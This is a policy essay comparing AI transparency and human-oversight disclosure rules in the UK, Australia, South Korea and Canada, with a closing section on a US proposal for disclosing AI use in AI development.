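One of the achievements the Government Digital Service lists for March 2026 is an evaluation of how well the records increase public understanding and trust. The service says this analysis of published records provided "insights" for future reporting, but its progress page gives no findings. Analysing the records can establish whether they are clear and complete, but researchers would have to ask people who had read them to find out whether they change anyone's trust. Even then, as in the survey experiments, a rise in trust would not show that the tools deserved it.

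Most people affected by a tool will probably never see its record. Public Law Project, a legal charity, recommends in *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector AI* (2024) that public bodies mention and link to the standard wherever people interact with a tool or are affected by it. People could then learn about the tool before it influenced a decision about them. The charity also wants a legally enforceable duty to publish.

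Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI* reports that, while the standard was still a pilot, a House of Lords committee wanted the government to make it mandatory and turn it into a register with power to penalise bodies that did not comply. Without a central register, the committee had found it "virtually impossible" to find out where the justice system used such technology. *UK public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights*, by the charity Glitch, says that the Commons' Public Accounts Committee, to which Glitch gave evidence, later called for better compliance.

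The most ambitious proposal came on 14 September 2026, when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its inquiry, which lasted more than a year, found that people often don't know AI is affecting them and that gaps in existing law can leave them without redress. In a summary of the report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee adds that having a "human in the loop" is not enough to make human involvement meaningful.

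The committee's plan would require anyone who deploys a system with significant effects on people to disclose its use and give a "full and comprehensible explanation" of its purpose, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). That would extend disclosure to councils and private companies, which the ATRS mandate leaves out. High-risk systems would also need approval before use, as Green proposed. The regulator could set transparency requirements and punish anyone who broke them.

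The government had two months to respond. It had promised legislation in July 2024 for developers of the most powerful AI models, but had not introduced a dedicated bill by the time the committee reported.

### One statement for each Australian agency

Australia's rule took effect in February 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* requires every statement to include:

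- why the agency uses AI or is considering it
- the broad areas in which it uses AI, such as service delivery or fraud detection, and the kinds of use, such as decision-making or image processing
- any use where the public may interact directly with AI, or feel significant effects from it, without human review
- how the agency monitors whether its systems work and protects the public from harm
- how it complies with the government's AI policy and with the law
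- when it last updated the statement

The agency must also give a contact email and review the statement at least once a year. It does not have to list individual uses, describe what its reviewers do or publish any measure of performance. A reader who wants to know whether AI contributed to a refused payment might learn only that the agency uses AI in "service delivery".

The policy exempts defence and the intelligence agencies, and only encourages government corporations to take part. The Australian Federal Police publishes a statement but withholds details of how it uses AI to protect sensitive capabilities, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Australian Federal Police* page. The Standard does not require those details.

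### Looking for the statements

In August 2025, six months after the deadline, researchers at the ADM+S centre tried to find the statements. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, 2026) reports that they found neither a central collection nor a public list of the agencies required to publish statements. They first searched as a technically skilled member of the public might, using a program that ran repeated Google searches of government websites. An early attempt retrieved the text of only 29 statements. They then obtained a list of federal bodies from the information commissioner's office, matched 198 of them to websites, and searched those sites, first automatically and then by hand.

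The researchers found 110 statements. The Standard recommends that agencies link to their statement from the main menu of their website, but very few had done so. The Digital Transformation Agency considered that the policy bound 92 agencies and that all of them had complied. The researchers found no statement for another 30 bodies that might be covered, though the agency regards these as outside the policy, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). No list of covered agencies had been published, so the public could not have known whether the policy applied to these bodies.

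The contents varied a great deal:

| What Weatherall and colleagues found | Statements out of 110 |
|---|---|
| The body does not use AI | 14 |
| A reader cannot tell whether the body uses AI | 5 |
| No mention of human oversight | 14, including 7 from bodies that use AI |
| No mention of an official accountable for AI | 11, including 8 from bodies that use AI |
| Text copied or paraphrased from the Standard without real information | 19 |

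Seven of the statements that don't describe human oversight come from agencies that use AI. These are more worrying than the others, because agencies that don't use AI have little oversight to describe. Some of the seven may even comply with the Standard, which requires an agency to identify uses that affect the public without human review. An agency that thinks it has no such uses could reasonably conclude that it need not describe its reviewers.

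Neither the policy nor the Standard sets a penalty for failing to comply. Weatherall and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce them in court, because Australian judges are reluctant to treat a breach of policy as a breach of law. They recommend that the Digital Transformation Agency publish all the statements in one place and at least note which ones may not meet the requirements.

### The same words from different agencies

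Researchers at the Australian National University have since built a tracker that collects the statements every day. In mid-2026 the tracker, ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, listed 126 agencies, of which 112 had published a statement, 11 were exempt and three had not yet published. These figures look better than ADM+S's, partly because the tracker uses a shorter list of agencies and partly because agencies had had more time. Only 60 percent of the agencies bound by the policy had met the first deadline, according to the law firm Mallesons' *AI transparency in Government leaderboard*.

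The tracker ignores punctuation, links and capitalisation when it looks for passages that appear in more than one statement. It found 175 groups of shared passages. It also calculates the share of each statement's length that neither matches another agency's text nor comes from a template. The federal health department's share was 0 percent. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* says that the method cannot establish who copied whom, and tracking began nine months after the first statements appeared. But much of the wording plainly came from the Digital Transformation Agency, which publishes a model statement.

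The Fair Work Ombudsman, which enforces workplace law, makes a typical statement about human oversight. It reports having no uses where the public may interact directly with AI or be "significantly impacted by AI or its outputs, without human review", according to the APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Ombudsman* page. The statement repeats the Standard's reporting category almost word for word, with "we do not have" in front. It could mean that AI has no significant effect on the public, or that it does and a person reviews the output. Weatherall and colleagues therefore want agencies to report effects and human review separately.

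Elsewhere in the statement, the Ombudsman says it uses AI internally for decision-making in compliance and fraud detection, and that staff verify every output and make every decision. So the second meaning seems more likely. The public still can't find out how long staff spend on each output or how often they reject one.

Shared wording makes statements easier to compare, which is one of the Standard's aims, and a small agency with no lawyers to spare may well copy a sentence that is true of its own work. But agencies that pay benefits, inspect workplaces and run museums review different things in different ways, so when they describe their oversight in the same words, readers learn little about any one of them. Original wording is not much better if the promise is just as general. The APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources* page shows that the department says, in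 its own words, that it does not use AI to make decisions affecting people "without human oversight", but a reader can't test that either.

The tracker reveals more about changes to statements. In February 2026 the Department of Veterans' Affairs rewrote its statement and removed promises that staff check all information from a tool called CLIKChat, that it would monitor its use of AI, and that it would review the statement every year, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Department of Veterans' Affairs* page. The department added other promises, including that trained staff would continue to decide claims when it tested a new document reader. Staff may still check CLIKChat's information, but someone who read only the new statement would not know that the department had promised these checks. An AI model, Claude, writes the tracker's summaries of such changes, so they may contain mistakes,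 but readers can compare them with the altered text.

### What each scheme lets a reader check

| A reader's question | British records | Australian statements |
|---|---|---|
| Does this body use AI at all? | Only if it has published a record | Usually |
| Which tool influenced my case? | Often, if the tool has a record | Rarely |
| What does the human reviewer do? | A short description for each tool | A general promise |
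| How often is the tool wrong? | Only if the body chooses to report it | No figure required |
| How often do reviewers overrule it? | No figure required | No figure required |
| Has the body failed to publish something? | Very hard to tell | Fairly easy, with a list of agencies |

The British design is better for someone with a question about a particular decision. A housing benefit claimant could look for the tool, read what the official is supposed to do and compare that with what happened, while an Australian claimant would have only a statement about the whole agency.

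Missing documents are easier to notice under the Australian design because outsiders can list the agencies and count the statements, as ADM+S and the tracker both did. No one can do the same for British tools without knowing which tools exist. Australia's government could get most of the benefits of both designs by having each agency publish a complete list of its significant uses of AI along with its statement. Some agencies already keep such a list. The Fair Work Ombudsman, for example, has an internal register of its in-scope uses, so it would mainly need to decide what to withhold.

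Neither scheme provides the figures that would show whether human oversight works. An agency that already records when its staff overrule a tool could publish them with little extra work. Publication would be harder for an agency that has never checked its tool's results, although the public has most reason to doubt that agency's reviewers.

### The case for starting with light requirements

The UK government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021) explains that officials released the first version early so that departments and councils could test it and suggest changes. Officials later exempted small bodies that do not serve the public, to spare them a disproportionate burden. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls its statements a "foundational" level of transparency and lets agencies add more. Bello y Villarino, Sinclair and Weatherall write in *Most Australian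 government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* (2025) that the scheme aimed to build trust without legislation.

There is a reasonable argument for starting with a simple form. In 2021 few governments had any experience with such records, and a demanding form might have led departments to delay or to dispute whether their tools were covered. An agency that has never listed its AI systems also has to find them before it can measure them. British officials learned from the early records, and in May 2025 they clarified the questions and separated the data used to build a model from the data it uses in operation.

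The argument depends on the requirements becoming stricter later, and so far they have barely done so. The British changes of 2025 mainly made the form easier to complete. Australia's revised Standard of December 2025 is substantially equivalent to the first one, according to Weatherall and colleagues. Meanwhile, agencies have copied the early wording from one another, and they will have to replace it if they are later asked for real detail. The British experience also suggests that officials learn rather little from voluntary disclosure, since it produced so few records.

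The British government is considering recommendations from an international review of its standard. In Australia, a privacy law passed in 2024 will require many federal agencies to include information about automated decision-making in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. Unlike the transparency statements, this information will be required by statute.

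## Disclosure duties and proposals for AI companies

The British and Australian schemes cover public bodies, but South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to companies. Article 34 requires those that offer "high-impact" AI to plan how they will explain its results and to have people supervise it. A government decree requires them to publish part of this information on their websites.

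The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET's English translation, 2025) defines AI as high-impact if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights and a company uses it in a listed area. These areas include hiring, loan assessments, school assessment, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, and public bodies' decisions about who qualifies for services.

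### From Article 34 to a web page

If a bank buys an AI tool that scores loan applications, South Korea's AI Basic Act divides the duties between the tool's developer and the bank, which counts as an operator because it uses the tool to serve customers. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains what each must do under the final decree and the science ministry's non-binding guidelines.

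The developer and the bank both need a plan for managing risks. The developer looks for risks in the design and the training data. The bank looks for risks in its own use of the tool, and updates its list as complaints and incidents come in. The bank also decides in advance who can get an explanation, when, and what it will contain. It must protect users, for example by letting them object to a decision. For human supervision, the developer sets criteria for when people should step in and builds an emergency stop. The bank applies those criteria and gives its staff the means to overrule the tool. Both record these measures in a "safety and trust document", which they keep for five years and give to the ministry on request.

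If the bank has not materially changed the tool, it can adopt the developer's measures for risk, explanation and user protection, but not for human supervision. That seems right, because the developer doesn't know how busy the bank's reviewers are or what their managers reward.

The public sees much less of this than the ministry can:

| Subject | What the company must post | What the ministry can request |
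|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Main points, including who is responsible for what | Full record |
| Explanation | Main points, including how to ask for one | Full record |
| User protection | Main measures | Full record |
| Human supervision | Name and contact details of the person in charge | Full record, including when staff step in |
| Error and override rates | Nothing | Whatever the company has recorded |

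Companies have to publish less about human supervision than about any other duty. A loan applicant could find out the name of the person to call, but not how long staff spend on a file or how often they overrule the score. The name is still useful as a starting point, but it could also provide the kind of cover Green describes if it belongs to a middle manager who did not choose the tool and has no power to withdraw it.

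The guideline on these duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, includes a blank form for the safety and trust document, a checklist and a completed example for hiring. These will help small companies and make the documents easier to compare. But Australian agencies copied much of their government's model statement, and Korean companies may likewise copy the guideline's wording into plans that are supposed to fit their own systems.

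### What is "technically feasible"

The explanation plan must cover the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data, but only as far as is technically feasible. Some limit is necessary because nobody can trace every reason for a very large model's output, so an absolute duty would amount to a ban on such models.

The limit depends on the model the company has chosen. A bank with a simple scorecard can state every point, so it owes the applicant a full explanation, while a bank with an opaque model can argue that only a rough one is feasible. This puts the heavier duty on the bank that took more care to be understood. Rudin's argument suggests that a better test is whether a readable model would have been feasible for the task. Under the guidelines, developers should build in technical means of explanation, but Eichen mentions no duty to justify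 choosing an opaque model.

The ministry could also read the phrase strictly. SHAP and similar methods can produce some explanation for almost any model, so a company could rarely claim that none was feasible. Applicants would then get an explanation, though it might be a list of contributions that changes with the baseline.

### Trade secrets and small fines

The drafts of the decree would let companies leave trade secrets out of what they post, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* and Asia Business Daily. The company would therefore first decide what is secret, whereas in the EU an authority or a court decides how much an applicant may see. The Korean ministry could still ask for the safety and trust document, but ordinary readers could not tell whether a company left something out because it was a trade secret or because it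 was embarrassing.

The ministry could fine a company for not posting its plans only if it first ordered the company to post them and the company refused. Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine: failing to tell users in advance about the AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, and disobeying a corrective order. The maximum is 30 million won, which Cooley, a law firm, puts at about $21,000. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a representative if it meets any of the set thresholds, one of which is annual revenue of 1 trillion won. For a company of that size, the maximum fine is 0.003 percent of revenue.

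The ministry is generally deferring investigations and these fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. It can still issue corrective orders, but a company that posted a vague plan in 2026, or none, ran little risk.

The grace period is due to end in January 2027. On 8 December 2026 Korea's employers' federation asked the government to extend it, according to *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”* (김, 2026). The federation argued that fining companies before the detailed criteria are settled would cause confusion. Smaller companies and start-ups also said they were not ready.

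### How human review can remove the duty to publish

An AI system used in a listed area is high-impact only if it could also significantly affect life, safety or rights, which the company must assess. Human review is often one of the factors in this assessment, though not for medical devices. According to Eichen, a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority examines the substance of its output and makes the final decision. It is more likely to be high-impact if the person merely approves the output.

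This gives companies a reason to take oversight seriously. But companies assess themselves, so a bank that considers its reviewers careful can conclude that its loan tool is not high-impact. The bank then doesn't have to post anything under Article 34, not even a name, and the public has only the bank's own judgment that the reviewers are careful.

Bansal and colleagues found that even reviewers with good reason to be careful can accept an AI's mistakes, so the bank's assessment may be sincere and still wrong. The bank has to document the assessment and can ask the ministry to confirm the result. A better rule would require companies to publish how often their reviewers overrule the system if they rely on human review to avoid the duties. In the EU, a company that judges its system not to be high-risk must at least enter it in the public database.

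At a seminar in Seoul in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned that a bank that builds its own AI tool could also try to avoid its duties by claiming that it provides loans, not AI, and so is neither a developer nor an operator. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that the bank might then not even tell applicants about the AI, although they need to know about it before they can challenge the result. Kang wants the government to rule out this reading of the law.

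The first draft of the decree gave the argument some support, because it waived the duty to notify users when a company used AI solely for its internal business. Eichen reads the notice duty as covering any business that uses a high-impact system to provide a service. That seems the better reading, because the Act's listed areas include loan assessments, which lenders usually carry out internally.

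### Too much paperwork or too little force

Industry groups objected to the rules before they took effect. CCIA (2025) had "serious concerns" about the transparency duties, the process for deciding which systems are high-impact, and the impact assessments. The software association BSA (2025) asked for more detailed guidance so that companies could predict what compliance would require.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, proposes replacing the self-assessments and documentation in Articles 33 to 35 with performance requirements, under which each ministry would set measurable outcomes for AI in its own field. It also recommends that South Korea's AI safety institute test systems already in use in high-impact sectors, track failures and publish its findings.

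ITIF is right that a company can complete every document and still run a bad system, as Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check suggests. ITIF's proposal is closer to Green's than the Act is in one respect, because the public would learn how systems perform. But a refused applicant would still need an explanation. South Korea could keep the duties to explain and supervise and also require companies to publish measured results.

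Other critics thought the rules were too weak. In *S. Korea*, Lee (2025) reports a backlash against the draft decree's limited scope and lack of attention to human rights risks, and quotes the verdict "effectively unregulated". IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that the government made the law's regulatory side "largely symbolic" by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach.

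The size of the fines supports the critics, though "symbolic" goes a little too far, since the ministry can also order corrections and demand the full documents. But it has mostly put that power aside for a year, so the power has had little effect so far. Both camps also have reason to want a clearer definition of high-impact AI. 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that industry was still worried about the criteria six months after the Act took effect, and a company can decide in any unclear case that it has nothing to publish.

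The Act may do little for people harmed by an AI system. Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service told the Seoul seminar that the Act does not deal adequately with compensation. Jung also advised lawmakers to assess the economic and social effects of any further regulation before adopting it.

### A flagged account in British Columbia

In Canada, the debate about disclosure in 2026 was largely about chatbots and one decision by staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a user's conversations several times, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. Human moderators reviewed them, and some wanted to alert the police, according to an opinion article in The Tyee (2026). The company banned the user but made no report, because it concluded that the account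 did not meet its standard of an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical ...".

In February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then took her own life. The Logic (2026) reports that OpenAI told the police about the messages only after the attack. Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, summoned the company's executives to Ottawa and said afterwards that they had offered no "substantial new safety protocols". The justice minister threatened regulation, and the premier of British Columbia called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police.

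As in a benefit office, a machine flagged a case, people examined the flag, and a rule determined what they could do about it. Better explanations of the flags would probably not have changed the outcome, because some moderators already saw the danger. They disagreed about the threshold, which the company had set for itself. The Tyee's article concludes that human reviewers are only as accountable as the institution they work in.

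### Publishing the standard for calling the police

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes making companies report more users to the police. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he argues that low reporting thresholds would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and could expose innocent people to police investigations. The same logic would extend to email, text messages and stored files.

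Invented numbers can illustrate his worry. Suppose staff review 10,000 flagged accounts in a year, and five of those users are planning an attack. If a lower threshold led staff to report 2,000 accounts, the police would receive reports about at least 1,995 people who were not planning an attack. Many Canadians might still accept this to stop five attacks, but they can't debate the trade-off if the company keeps its threshold and totals secret.

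Geist therefore wants companies to publish their safety policies, including the standard staff use to decide whether to go beyond flagging content or banning a user. He also wants them to publish yearly totals of their disclosures to governments and police. If a published standard seemed too strict, the government could develop a uniform one. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he said OpenAI's approach sounded "quite reasonable", but that it shouldn't take a meeting between a minister and executives to find out what the policies are.

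People can dispute a published standard before a tragedy occurs. But they could not tell from it whether staff had applied it properly to a particular account, and privacy rules out publishing the conversations. People would also learn little from the yearly totals alone. A company that reported 40 users to the police would publish the same figure whether its staff had reviewed 100 accounts or 100,000. To put that figure in context, it would also have to publish the number of accounts flagged, the number a person reviewed, and the number in which staff disagreed about alerting the police.

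Checking individual decisions requires a regulator with access to the records. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wants to bring chatbots under online harms law, partly because no Canadian regulator had the power to scrutinise what OpenAI decided. Doing so would complement Geist's proposal, since a regulator can only hold staff to a written standard.

### The Canadian consultation

Canada's federal government opened a public consultation on AI transparency in July 2026. It asked how to regulate deepfakes, chatbots and AI agents, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* (2026). The stated aim was to build public trust, which the country's National AI Strategy commits to doing, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian government consults on increasing AI transparency*. The consultation closed in late September.

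In *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, Geist (2026) turned his argument into a proposed statute. It would require companies to publish their safety and escalation policies, identify the works in their training data, and report each year on government and police demands for user data. His March wording was better suited to cases like Tumbler Ridge because it covered all disclosures to the police. When OpenAI decided not to report the user in that case, it had received no demand for the user's data.

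Other responses differed on how far disclosure should go. The Canadian Bar Association favoured a proportionate, risk-based approach over labelling every use of AI, according to CBA National Magazine's *Advancing AI transparency* (2026). OpenMedia (2026), a digital rights group, warned of destructive consequences if Canada gives corporations unchecked power over AI.

Two bills overlap with the consultation. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, would impose a duty to act responsibly on chatbot companies. Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*, quotes an advocate who says the bill's effectiveness depends heavily on the details. Bill C-36 would reform privacy law, but Geist doubts that it will make automated decisions more transparent before 2030. Someone refused a loan by an algorithm may therefore wait longer for disclosure than a chatbot user.

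### When AI helps to build AI

In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require AI companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. According to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), this would give the US government a closer look at AI's role in that work, while a task force under Jay Clayton shapes the government's relationship with developers.

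In this setting, the company's own engineers and researchers oversee the AI, and a company could describe the AI's role in detail without describing theirs. For example, a report that AI wrote 90 percent of the code for a new model could be true whether engineers read every line or approved everything unread. Officials in Washington could tell the difference only if the company also reported which changes a person had to approve, how often that person rejected one, and how many faults were found afterwards. Giving officials a closer look would also not make the information public, so outsiders would still depend on officials to ask for those figures and act on them.
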